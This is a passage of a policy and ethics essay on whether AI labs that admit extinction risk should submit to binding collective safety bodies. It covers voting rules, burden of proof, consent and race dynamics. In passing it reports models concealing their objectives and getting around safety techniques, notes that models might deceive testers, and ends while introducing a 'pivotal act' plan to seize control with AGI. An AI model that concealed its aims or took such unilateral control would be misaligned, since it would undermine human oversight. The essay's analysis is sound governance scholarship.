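# Should AI developers who accept a risk of human extinction be bound by collective safety bodies?

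## What it would mean to bind an AI developer to a collective safety body

Frontier developers, or labs, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The heads of several of them say publicly that the technology could cause human extinction. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, released a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, among the signatories. Their companies have since continued to build more capable models.

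The belief has lasted too. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, made public on 26 October 2026, Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In a passage that Mills (2026) highlights in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, the company also conceded that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, posted on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, than build it in a way that gives up human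 control. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

A developer can consistently believe that AI is dangerous and still build it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. But this reasoning leaves Amodei's own company to judge how fast is too fast, and the people who would die if it judged wrongly have no part in the decision. This raises the question of whether such a developer owes it to those people to accept the rulings of a body it does not control.

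An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Permanently losing control to AI systems would count even if everybody survived. A *safety body* is an organisation that sets or applies safety conditions to developers' work and has members or judges from outside any single developer. Its decisions are *binding* if they have consequences that the developer cannot waive on its own, such as a refused licence, a penalty or expulsion.

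Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in running the company, shows why the definitions matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Such a body may restrain a company in ordinary times, but it does not bind the company in the case this question is about, when the founders and staff are all convinced that they should go ahead.

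By the end of 2026, all three chief executives who signed in 2023 had asked for some form of shared rules. Hassabis called for a standards body in July, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*. This general agreement still leaves four choices open, and a body that is strict on three of them can be powerless because of the fourth.

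### Who is covered

If the duty comes from the belief, it falls only on developers who hold the belief. This is somewhat fair, since a chief executive who puts the danger at one in ten has little reason to complain when other people take the figure seriously. But it also gives every company a reason to stop acknowledging the danger. Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 statement, as the Center for AI Safety noted at the time, so a rule for signatories would not have bound Meta. Mowshowitz already complains that Anthropic's prospectus plays down the danger and mentions existential risk only briefly. If such passages created legal duties, the company's lawyers would have reason to cut them further.

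A rule that binds developers who admit a risk of extinction would have to specify whose estimate counts as the company's, because people within a company hold different estimates and may move to another company. John Schulman is listed as a co-founder of OpenAI among the signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, but by July 2026, when he signed a second statement on the dangers of fast progress, he was chief scientist of Thinking Machines. In September 2026 a researcher left Anthropic, warning that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). The State of AI reported that the colleague was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, and that he stayed in the job. A prospectus signed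 by a company's officers would be better evidence of the company's own estimate than a remark on social media.

Covering every frontier developer avoids these puzzles, but it would have to be justified by the danger itself, whether or not a developer admits it. Only governments could enforce it, since some developers will not consent. Universal coverage also addresses the complaint that labs make most often. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement that Schulman signed, 1,171 employees of frontier companies wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. A body that bound only the worried labs would hold them back while the others caught up.

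The two grounds are compatible. A lab's belief that AI could cause human extinction could oblige it to join a safety body now, before any law requires it, and the danger itself gives legislators a reason to require the other labs to join. The hard case is the period before such a law, when a lab that joins is alone or nearly alone.

### Who sits on it

Rival labs know the technology best and are the hardest to mislead. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* calls for frontier labs to agree on shared safety principles, which comes close to a safety body made up of labs. But a lab on such a body would be tempted to obstruct a competitor, because it gains when the competitor has to wait, and to trade favours, because it will soon want approval for its own work. Agreements among competitors to slow down may also break competition law. A more serious problem is that everyone on a body made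 up only of labs has chosen to build. Such a body meets the definition of a safety body because it has members from outside any single developer, but even its unanimous consent would come only from people who have already accepted the risk.

Outside scientists have no product to sell. They do depend on the labs for access to the models, and nobody elected them.

Only governments, of those on the list, can compel labs to comply, but they also have other dealings with the labs. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A district court found in August that the government had retaliated against the company. But in September an appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain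 risk, Nolan reports, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case. A lab in that position could reasonably fear that officials on a safety body would withhold approval as a way to settle an unrelated dispute.

That leaves the public, who bear the risk. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI wrote that people around the world should democratically decide on the bounds for AI systems, but that it did not yet know how to design the mechanism. A citizens' panel, elected delegates and a seat for an advocate would each represent the public in a different sense. All of them would find it hard to judge a technical safety case without help from the scientists or the labs.

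### What it can do

The weakest power a safety body can have is to advise, which never binds the developer. A body with more authority can publish what it finds. The developer cannot control publication if it has no veto over the text, but publication harms it only if customers, investors or legislators react. Stronger bodies can delay a step until the developer meets a condition, and the strongest can refuse it outright. Delay and refusal bind the developer if it cannot go ahead anyway.

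Under Amodei's plan, outside evaluators with employee-like access to each lab would mostly check and report. The post by Altman and Brockman goes further, proposing that a lab show adequate safeguards before it passes each threshold of capability. But as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they do not say who would check, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

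When the body can use its power also matters. Inspectors check most products before sale, but an AI model can do harm even before its release, because developers use new models internally. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research, and that misbehaviour in this work could introduce flaws into the training of later models. A body that reviewed only public releases would examine a model only after the developer had already used it for such work.

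Penalties imposed after a disaster do little to prevent extinction, because a fine deters a company only if it expects both itself and the regulator to survive. Even for disasters well short of extinction, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover the losses. A safety body's power to reduce existential risk must therefore come mostly from what it can do beforehand.

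### How it decides

In a hypothetical case, a lab wants to start a training run with ten times the computing power of its last one. The safety body has seven members: two from rival labs, two outside scientists, two government officials and one person who represents the public. The lab has no vote. Six members think the safeguards are good enough, but one of the scientists objects because tests of whether the lab's previous model hid its aims were inconclusive.

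Under *consensus to proceed*, a risky step goes ahead only if nobody objects. If a scientist objects to a run, the lab cannot proceed with it until it satisfies the scientist or changes its plan.

Under *consensus to stop*, the step goes ahead unless every member agrees to forbid it. The run starts, and it would still start if five more of the seven members agreed with the scientist. The one holdout could be a rival lab planning a similar run for the spring.

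| Members who object, out of seven | Consensus to proceed | Majority | Consensus to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | starts | starts | starts |
| 1 | waits | starts | starts |
| 3 | waits | starts | starts |
| 4 | waits | waits | starts |
| 6 | waits | waits | starts |
| 7 | waits | waits | waits |

Both consensus rules require unanimity, but they differ in what happens without it. A charter with only the words "the body decides by consensus" therefore doesn't settle whether labs may train when members disagree. If labs may train until the body orders them to stop, the least worried member can block that order, whereas if labs need the body's permission to train, the most worried member can block a run. The proposal at issue for AI developers is consensus to proceed, or something close to it, such as a rule under which two objections block a run but one does not.

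A consensus rule that lets one member block a training run can also keep that member from stopping it later. Suppose the scientist relents, the run starts, and in its third week the model begins to behave oddly in tests. The scientist now wants a halt. If halting is a new decision that needs consensus, all seven members must agree to it. To keep a single objection effective after the run starts, the body has to approve training only for a limited period, then require consensus again to continue.

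If proceeding requires consensus, one member can delay a training run that would have been safe, whether from excessive caution or because waiting helps the member's employer, and everybody loses whatever good the model would have done in the meantime. Mathematical models can show how often each rule leads to the wrong decision, depending on how well the members judge and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

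Having no collective body also amounts to a decision rule. Without a law or agreement, each lab decides for itself, so a dangerous step can be stopped only by consensus among the labs, and nobody else has a vote. Mowshowitz infers from the prospectus that Anthropic will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. That position is understandable under this rule, since one lab's restraint does not prevent the step.

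A safety body needs a *burden of proof* as well as a voting rule. The burden of proof determines whether the developer must show that a step is safe or the overseers must show that it is dangerous. In the invented case, the tests gave no clear result. If the developer has the burden, an unclear result counts against the run, and the other six members should perhaps have objected too. If the overseers have it, the scientist should give way, because the tests did not show that the run was dangerous. A body that needs only a majority but puts the burden on the developer can therefore be stricter than one that needs consensus to proceed but puts the burden on itself.

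Who bears the burden of proof may come to matter more than the voting rule. Anthropic disclosed that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment with human intentions "may decline as a result". If it does, unclear results will become more common, and the burden of proof will decide more cases.

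### What evidence can and cannot settle

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether developers should accept such a body. Moral arguments address what people owe to those whose lives they put at risk. Mathematical models estimate how often voting rules produce wrong decisions, and experiments and statistical studies test whether real groups, auditors and industry programmes behave as the models assume. Nuclear power, biology and medicine each have decades of experience with outside oversight of dangerous work. Surveys show who the public and AI researchers think should decide, and the labs' conduct indicates which promises they keep.

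None of this establishes a duty by itself. Even if someone proved with a model that requiring consensus to proceed prevents most disasters, a lab could accept the proof and still deny that the safety body has any authority over it. The history of reactor inspection may show that operators came to accept their inspectors, but not that they were right to. A survey can establish that most people want a veto, but they can be mistaken about what they are owed. Moral argument might establish that a lab must submit to a competent and fair body, but not whether such a body can exist or would stay competent once exposed to the labs' money and disputes between governments.

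## What developers who accept a risk of extinction owe to everyone else

The moral case for binding AI developers starts from the ordinary idea that if one person's decision could kill others, those others have some claim to a say in it. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) illustrates this with a passenger who is riding in a taxi with two close relatives when the bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström compares this driver with Sam Altman, who in August 2025 was about to release OpenAI's model GPT-5.

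Häggström notes three differences between Altman and the taxi driver. First, nobody has a reliable figure for the risk of a new AI model. Second, far more is at stake with AI, for good as well as ill. Third, the driver asked the passengers, while Altman has not asked the people he puts at risk. Häggström thinks that each difference gives Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. This is doubtful for the second difference, because the benefits grow along with the danger. If each passenger has 40 years left to live, a 1% risk of death reduces their expected life by nearly five months to save five minutes, so self-interest is reason enough to refuse. An AI that cured major diseases might add decades to people's lives, enough to outweigh the risk. But even if the risk were worth taking, the driver would have no right to accept it on the passengers' behalf, and the same applies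 to AI developers.

Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Anyone who exposes other people to a serious risk of death owes them a justification.
2. The developer itself believes that its work creates such a risk.
3. The people at risk have not agreed to it and cannot get out of its way.
4. So the developer may not be the sole judge of whether to go ahead.

### Why risking a death needs a justification

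Everyone puts other people at some risk. Driving through a town makes it slightly more likely that each resident will die that day. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. The hard question is what can override this right, which Hansson calls the exemption problem.

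One possible solution is a cut-off, so that risks below, say, one in a million need no justification. The philosopher Robert Nozick saw a difficulty with this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) recounts. People who believe in rights hold that stealing even a penny violates them. If there is no minimum size for a harm, it is hard to see what would justify a minimum probability.

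Risk analysts usually weigh total benefits against total risks. Hansson objects that this ignores who bears the risk. Suppose gas is leaking in a factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas over 10,000 neighbours, who would each have a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 10, so by total risk the manager should send in the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse to send him in, because doing so would be unfair to him.

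Hansson bases his own answer on exchange. Drivers endanger one another, and each gains from the freedom to drive. People can also exchange different risks and benefits. A family may live near a factory whose goods it never buys, and buy goods from a distant factory that pollutes someone else's air. But a society could give all its dangerous work to one class, leaving its members barely better off than if they lived outside that society. Hansson therefore permits a risk only if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that benefits the person at risk.

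AI developers would struggle to show that they meet this rule. Drivers impose similar risks on each other, whereas people outside the labs do not put anyone inside them at comparable risk. Widely shared benefits might make up for that, but the labs' shareholders stand to gain much more than other people, and a villager who never uses AI would die in the same catastrophe as an investor. The developers would die too, so like the taxi driver they have a reason to be careful, but sharing the danger does not entitle them to accept it for everyone else.

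T. M. Scanlon's contractualism leads to a similar test. It holds that an action is right only if the agent can justify it to each person, under principles that nobody could reasonably reject on their own behalf, and that small benefits to many people cannot add up to outweigh one person's death. But contractualists disagree about whether to judge a risk by each person's prospects beforehand (*ex ante*) or by what people end up suffering (*ex post*).

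*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains the disagreement with a case from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, independently of the others. If full health counts as 10, life with a paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0, the risky vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child beforehand and the safe one 8. Frick would choose the risky one. But about 1,000 children would then die, and each of them would have a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg would under the safe vaccine. An ex post contractualist would therefore choose the safe vaccine, and Rüger defends an amended version of ex post contractualism.

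The dispute over whether to count people's complaints before or after the outcome is known matters less for extinction. When a million children face independent risks, somebody will almost certainly die, even though each child is very likely to live. With extinction, either everybody dies or nobody does, so the chance that somebody dies is the same as the chance that any particular person does.

Another version of the theory could be stricter. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues that a complaint should be discounted when the objective chance of harm is low, but not merely because people don't know whether the harm will happen. Once a model has been trained, it may already be settled whether releasing it will end in disaster, even if the developer can only estimate the risk at 10%. If it will, the victims' complaint keeps its full weight on this view, and the developer cannot discount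 it by citing the estimated 90% chance of safety. The rule is hard to follow because the developer does not know which case it is in, but it gives the developer a strong reason to find out.

People who take everyday risks with others' lives can promise to pay for any damage. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that such compensation is often part of what justifies the risk. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

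None of this automatically favours stopping, because delay also harms people. In an invented example, a new AI system would expose a healthy ten-year-old with 70 years ahead to a 10% risk of death, so the child loses seven years of expected life if the developer goes ahead. A patient with a fatal illness has a 20% chance that the same system would find a cure in time, and would then live another 40 years, so the patient loses eight years of expected life if the developer waits. With these numbers the patient has the stronger complaint, and a contractualist would have to take it seriously. A developer who has to justify a risk to each person must answer both the child and the patient, and pointing to a large total benefit is not enough to do that.

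### How large a risk is serious

Häggström would not object to a model with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation. Crossing a street is probably more likely to set off a global catastrophe, just as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War in 1914. A one-in-a-million chance is already uncomfortable, because a millionth of 8 billion people is 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But Häggström will not condemn a release on that calculation alone, because decision theorists still dispute whether it makes sense to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

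Hansson gives another reason to be wary of such sums. If a seat-belt law cuts a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will actually die each year, because chance variations mostly cancel out over many accidents. Extinction can happen only once, so its risk doesn't average out this way, and no possible outcome of the AI risk is 8,000 deaths.

These doubts are weaker at the probabilities that developers themselves give. Dario Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% implies between 800 million and 2 billion expected deaths, but people can object to a one-in-ten chance of dying without calculating expected deaths.

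Counting future generations greatly increases the expected loss of life. Häggström cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that 10¹⁶ people could yet live on Earth, which means that a one-in-a-million risk of extinction carries an expected loss of 10 billion lives. Häggström considers this an impractical detour when AI threatens people who are alive now. There is also a philosophical reason to avoid it. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran argues that giving priority to the far future conflicts with plausible doubts about adding up many people's claims. Similar doubts lead contractualists to consider each person separately, so a contractualist case against the labs is stronger if it rests on the risk to people alive now.

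Some people might still think a small risk worth taking. Aaronson, a computer scientist then working with OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" in the February 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?* as the highest probability of existential catastrophe the person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson's own parameter "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the extinction risk a person would accept from continued AI development. Häggström gives no personal figure but says it is far below the present risk, which Häggström puts well into double-digit percentages. Even by Aaronson's more generous standard, the low end of Amodei's estimate is five times the acceptable maximum.

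Häggström warns against applying a figure such as 2% to each release. If a 2% risk of extinction is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7 as well, and for every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. With a risk *p* at each release, the chance of surviving *n* releases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 2%, that chance is 50.3% after 34 releases and 49.3% after 35, so from the 35th release on, humanity is more likely to be extinct than alive. This holds even if the releases are not independent, provided that 2% is the risk at each one given that humanity survived the earlier ones. To keep the total risk over 35 releases to 2%, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. Aaronson would accept 2% in exchange for the answers to all the great questions, but a single release might settle very few of them.

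*On extinction risk over time and AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes this reasoning further. It argues that people who will accept a risk of extinction for a good enough reason will keep finding good reasons until extinction happens, so they must refuse now. This follows only if the risk does not fall fast enough from one release to the next. If the first release carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total stays below 2% forever. A commenter on the essay also pointed out that success might make the world safe enough that nobody needs to gamble again. A lab could reasonably hope for this, but it would need evidence that its next model was the last dangerous one.

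The total risk is what matters, and no single company controls it. If five labs each accepted a 2% risk of causing extinction over their whole existence, humanity would face a risk of almost 10%. This is a reason to keep some shared account of the risk, even if every lab is honest and careful.

Humanity's survival after OpenAI released GPT-5 does not prove that the decision to release it was right. In one of Hansson's examples, an engineer sends a heavy load over a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing. The bridge holds, but the engineer still should have reinforced it. Häggström gives the example of the Trinity nuclear test of 1945, which went ahead although those in charge could not be certain that it would not ignite the atmosphere.

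### Developers who deny the danger

So far the argument has relied on what the developer believes about the risk, which rewards developers for believing, or at least saying, that the risk is low. This is also morally odd. Suppose that two labs have equally dangerous models and identical test results, but one puts the risk of extinction at 10% and the other dismisses it as science fiction. The people at risk have the same complaint against both labs, and perhaps a stronger one against the lab that refused to consider the risk.

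The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who throws a brick off a high building without checking whether anyone is below. The thrower cannot plead ignorance, because the wrong was failing to look. The same entry notes that risk, in ordinary speech, is partly a fact about the world. Someone who wonders whether a grass snake is poisonous is in no danger of being poisoned, because grass snakes have no poison. Likewise, a dangerous model is still dangerous when its developer feels sure it is safe.

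The duty should therefore follow from the evidence available to the developer. The second premise becomes that the developer has good reason, given this evidence, to believe its work creates a serious risk. On this version, the duty exists whether or not the developer admits the danger, but admitting it removes the excuse of ignorance. Häggström uses the labs' public statements in this way. Altman spoke repeatedly in 2023 of "lights out for all of us" as the worst case, and Amodei gave a figure, so neither can claim not to have known. Their admissions are also evidence about similar models that rivals build, because they come from people who know the technology well, so a rival gains little by staying silent.

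The drawback of this repair is that a developer can dispute the evidence, whereas it can hardly dispute its own estimate. Somebody then has to decide how good the evidence is. In an online debate, a reader pressed Häggström for a calculation behind the double-digit figures. Häggström refused, saying the uncertainties were too large for a calculation to be more than decoration. A lab that denies the danger could ask for the same calculation and get the same reply.

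Häggström places the burden of proof on developers, who should have to show before deployment that the risk is small. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), which doubts that general intelligence has long-term value at all, also places the burden on those who want to build it, but does not call for a ban. One of Hansson's examples helps explain why developers should bear this burden. A person who has carefully checked a revolver may say they know it is empty, and still object if someone points it at their head and asks to pull the trigger. The objection is rational because higher stakes call for more proof.

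But a burden of proof that nobody could meet would amount to a ban. Häggström argues that the labs' own safety tests cannot establish that a model is safe. No finite set of tests covers every situation, a capable model might deceive its testers, and the testers have to use the model before they know whether that is safe. If that is right and the law required proof of safety, no frontier model would pass. A safety body would have to accept weaker evidence than proof and specify in advance what evidence is enough.

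### Consent from eight billion people

Nobody can move away from a global catastrophe. A person who signs up for a chatbot perhaps accepts the risks of that product, but hardly the risk that its successors will kill everyone, and people who never signed up would die too. So the premise that people have neither agreed to the risk nor been free to leave is true, but it is less clear whether it matters.

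Developers might argue that they don't need other people's agreement if the benefits are large enough. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only people now alive are counted. For example, suppose a person expects to live *L* more years without superintelligence and *G* more years if it goes well, and that a catastrophe means immediate death. Building superintelligence then raises that person's life expectancy if the risk of catastrophe is below 1 − *L*/*G*. For someone who would live 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,000 if it goes well, the limit is 96%.

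The result depends heavily on the hoped-for 1,000 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, a person with ten years left would gain at any risk below 67%, but a child with 80 years left would gain only at a risk below 20%. Their limits differ, yet one decision has to cover everyone. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the defence against critics was that counting only existing people may be one component of a fuller moral view. Häggström calls the position "abhorrent" in *Full speed ahead*.

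Yet the surgical comparison supports asking the public for permission. A surgeon who is sure that an operation is worth the risk still needs the patient's consent, and patients with the same illness choose differently. In the online debate, the reader was willing to accept a 1% risk of extinction and to think seriously about 20%. Häggström answered that ordinary people "should be asked for permission before we set the world on fire". Surgeons do operate without consent in an emergency when the patient is unconscious and cannot be asked, but the public can be asked about AI.

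Asking people whether they accept a risk is different from giving each of them a veto. In medicine, a patient's refusal is final. Häggström, drawing on Hansson's work, describes why this is hard to extend to engineering. If everyone affected by a project can veto it, large projects stop. Hansson imagines one resident blocking a neighbour's car while the neighbour blocks the resident's coal fire, until everyone lives in "a society of stalemates". But if people have no veto, some will bear the consequences without having agreed, and it is misleading to call that informed consent.

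This defeats the idea that every individual should have a veto over every risk. It is a weaker objection to a consensus rule in a safety body, where only a handful of members would hold vetoes, and only over steps that might lead to extinction. But the members' agreement is not everyone's consent, so the body needs another source of authority.

Philosophers have tried to derive that authority from hypothetical consent, by asking what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. John Rawls thought they would choose the arrangement in which the worst-off people do best, while John Harsanyi thought they would choose the one with the highest expected benefit. Harsanyi's choosers might accept a risk of extinction for a large enough gain, but Rawls's would be much harder to persuade. Hansson concludes that nobody has shown that people with different attitudes to risk would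 reach a consensus.

Actual democratic authorisation looks more promising. Häggström thinks it would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who understood the issue, and that neither exists at present. People accept that a majority can expose a minority to danger, for instance by raising a speed limit or going to war. A vote could also authorise an institution and its rules, so that the public would not have to judge every training run.

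Authorising the risk by democratic vote has two serious problems. First, the United States, where the leading labs are, has about 4% of the world's people, and an election there would not represent the rest. Second, people accept losing an ordinary vote partly because they can try again, but nobody could reverse a decision that ended in extinction. A bare majority in one country therefore seems too little, although a large majority across many countries, with protection for those who would gain least, might be enough. I think democratic authorisation can replace individual consent only in such a demanding form. The public might still say yes, and the reader in the debate advised Häggström not to take the result of a referendum for granted.

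Aaronson raises a historical objection, asking who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, electric power or cars. Nobody did, and the world is better for it. But none of those inventors had good reason to think their invention might kill everyone, and societies could correct the mistakes they made with these inventions. Aaronson's example of nuclear power is harder to dismiss, because people who can refuse a risk can also refuse wrongly. Aaronson argues that activists who felt certain they were saving the world helped to block nuclear power, and so increased the use of fossil fuels.

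### Who may judge the justification

A developer could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion. It could agree that it owes people a justification and reply that the expected benefits are enormous and its safeguards are good. The argument therefore also needs the premise that nobody with a large stake in the answer should decide alone whether the justification is good enough.

In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) sorts people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or decide on it, and then looks for troubling combinations of these roles. An AI lab's leaders have all three roles. Most other people are exposed and may benefit, but have no say in the decision. The leaders also stand to gain wealth and influence that few others will share, which could bias their judgement even if they are honest.

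AI developers may also have atypical values. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, asserts that a large fraction of people in AI development lean towards utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing. Even if that is an overstatement, people who find the risk intolerable are less likely to take the job. People inside a lab will therefore tend to have higher Faust parameters than people outside it. Expertise in machine learning doesn't show whose parameter is correct, so a developer may know better than anyone how dangerous its model is and still have no special authority on how much danger other people should accept.

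With this premise added, I think the argument succeeds against a developer acting as sole judge, but it does not establish who should judge instead. When the passengers refuse, the taxi driver should wait for the bridge to come down rather than ask a panel of taxi drivers. Similarly, a developer that cannot justify the risk might have to stop. Häggström concludes that the labs' present course is morally impermissible and calls for strict regulation in the United States followed by binding international agreements, not for a body that decides by consensus.

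Anyone who prefers a collective body to stopping development has to assume that a careful developer does some good by continuing, perhaps because others would build the technology anyway. Anyone who prefers it to a public regulator has to assume that governments will act too late, or that no government can regulate all the developers. A developer can owe everyone a justification whether or not any of these assumptions is true.

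## The case for careful developers acting on their own judgement

A developer that owes the public a justification may have a good one. It can argue that powerful AI is coming whatever it does, and that the world is safer if a careful company is among those building it. This is *unilateral benevolent development*, which means building a dangerous technology on one's own judgement in the expectation of doing it more safely than others would. People who hold this view can take the danger fully seriously and still think that refusing to take part would leave the work to less scrupulous people.

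Defenders of careful developers acting on their own judgement often combine several claims. They say that others would build the technology anyway, that a careful lab at the forefront spreads good practice, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. They also say that delay would lead to deaths that AI-driven medicine could prevent, and that a collective body might be slow, wrong or captured by particular interests. These claims support different conclusions. For example, a lab could be right that its departure would make the world more dangerous and still have no good reason to reject outside control.

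### Pulling rivals upwards

If others will build AI anyway, a lab may do no good by leaving, but staying does good only if the lab makes AI safer, preferably including the AI that other companies build. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) gives the fullest account of how a lab might do this.

Amodei describes a "race to the top" that starts when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and job candidates choose the company partly because of it. Amodei asks each candidate who accepts an offer to tell the companies they turned down about the practice. Amodei writes that once a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in it. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also copy the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and its published risk analyses can help the public oversee the whole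 industry.

Amodei denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that leading the field, which helps a company push its rivals to improve, also speeds the field up. He says Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years and has made many mistakes, but has also repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

The mechanism is plausible because labs compete hard for researchers, but the evidence for its strength is one chief executive's recollection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what recruits care about. Expensive practices are also probably less likely to spread this way. A rival can publish a safety report to please recruits,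 but it will be much less willing to hold back a model for six months, and recruits who own shares in the company may not want it to.

Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic is running two races, one to the top and one to superintelligence, and draws its competitors into both. That might be acceptable if the standard of safety at the top were high enough, but Mowshowitz considers it woefully inadequate. A company can also race to the top from second place, as Amodei concedes in a footnote, though he adds that the effect is weaker from there. So someone who accepts the race-to-the-top argument still needs a separate reason for Anthropic to lead.

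### Does the careful lab lower the risk?

Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of an existential catastrophe would be 20% without the careful lab. The lab's safety work, including whatever its rivals copy, cuts that risk by a fifth, to 16%. But the lab also makes competition fiercer, which gives everyone less time to make AI safe and adds 5 percentage points. The risk is now 21%, slightly higher than it would be without the lab, even though the lab's safety work was valuable.

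The lab lowers the total risk only if *a*, the risk its acceleration adds, is less than *s* × *r*, where *r* is the risk without the lab and *s* is the share of that risk its safety work removes. Here *s* × *r* is 4 percentage points, so the lab does good only if its acceleration adds less than 4 points.

| Invented case | Risk without the lab | After its safety work | Added by acceleration | Risk with the lab |
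|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab leads | 20% | 16% | 5 points | 21% |
| Its safety work removes a quarter of the risk | 20% | 15% | 5 points | 20% |
| The lab stays in second place | 20% | 17% | 2 points | 19% |
| Its rivals are more dangerous | 50% | 40% | 5 points | 45% |

Small changes in the assumptions change the answer. If the safety work removes a quarter of the risk instead of a fifth, the lab leaves the total risk unchanged. The same is true if its safety work also reduces the risk it adds, because four-fifths of 25% is 20%. Nobody can measure any of these quantities to within a few percentage points. The last row shows that the worse a lab thinks its rivals are, the more easily it can justify itself, and most companies readily think badly of their competitors.

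At present the lab makes these estimates itself. Its staff see their own safety work every day, but they cannot observe most of the acceleration, which happens through decisions inside other companies. Its leaders also have a personal stake in continuing. Even honest people in that position could easily overestimate *s* and underestimate *a*. If several labs make the calculation separately, the most optimistic one goes ahead even if the others hold back, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

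Things get worse when every lab reasons this way, even if every lab is right. Suppose there are only two labs, equally careful, and either one alone would create a risk of 20%. When both operate, the second lab's safety work cuts that risk by a fifth, to 16%, but competition between them adds 3 points, bringing it to 19%. Each can truthfully claim that the risk would rise to 20% if it left. But if both left and nobody replaced them, neither would create any risk. Each lab has correctly worked out the effect of leaving on its own, but has treated the other's presence as fixed.

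"Others will build it anyway" is therefore a reason for a careful developer not to quit on its own, and also a reason to want an agreement that covers everyone, including newcomers. One lab's restraint can still reduce the risk somewhat. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three racing labs, and in that model one lab that slows to the pace of a common rule achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the rule would bring if it bound all three. A careful lab that leads may also provoke its rivals into taking more risks, if real companies behave like the participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where being behind pushed people towards unsafe choices.

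### Building it first to stop everyone else

An older and more drastic plan would get rid of the careless rivals altogether. One group would build AI that reliably did what the group wanted, and then use it to shut down every other project. Supporters call such a step a *pivotal act*. Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, sets out the argument, which Critch had heard from dozens of people, in three steps:

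1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across the board, could cause extinction unless its makers align it very carefully with human values.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes extinction.
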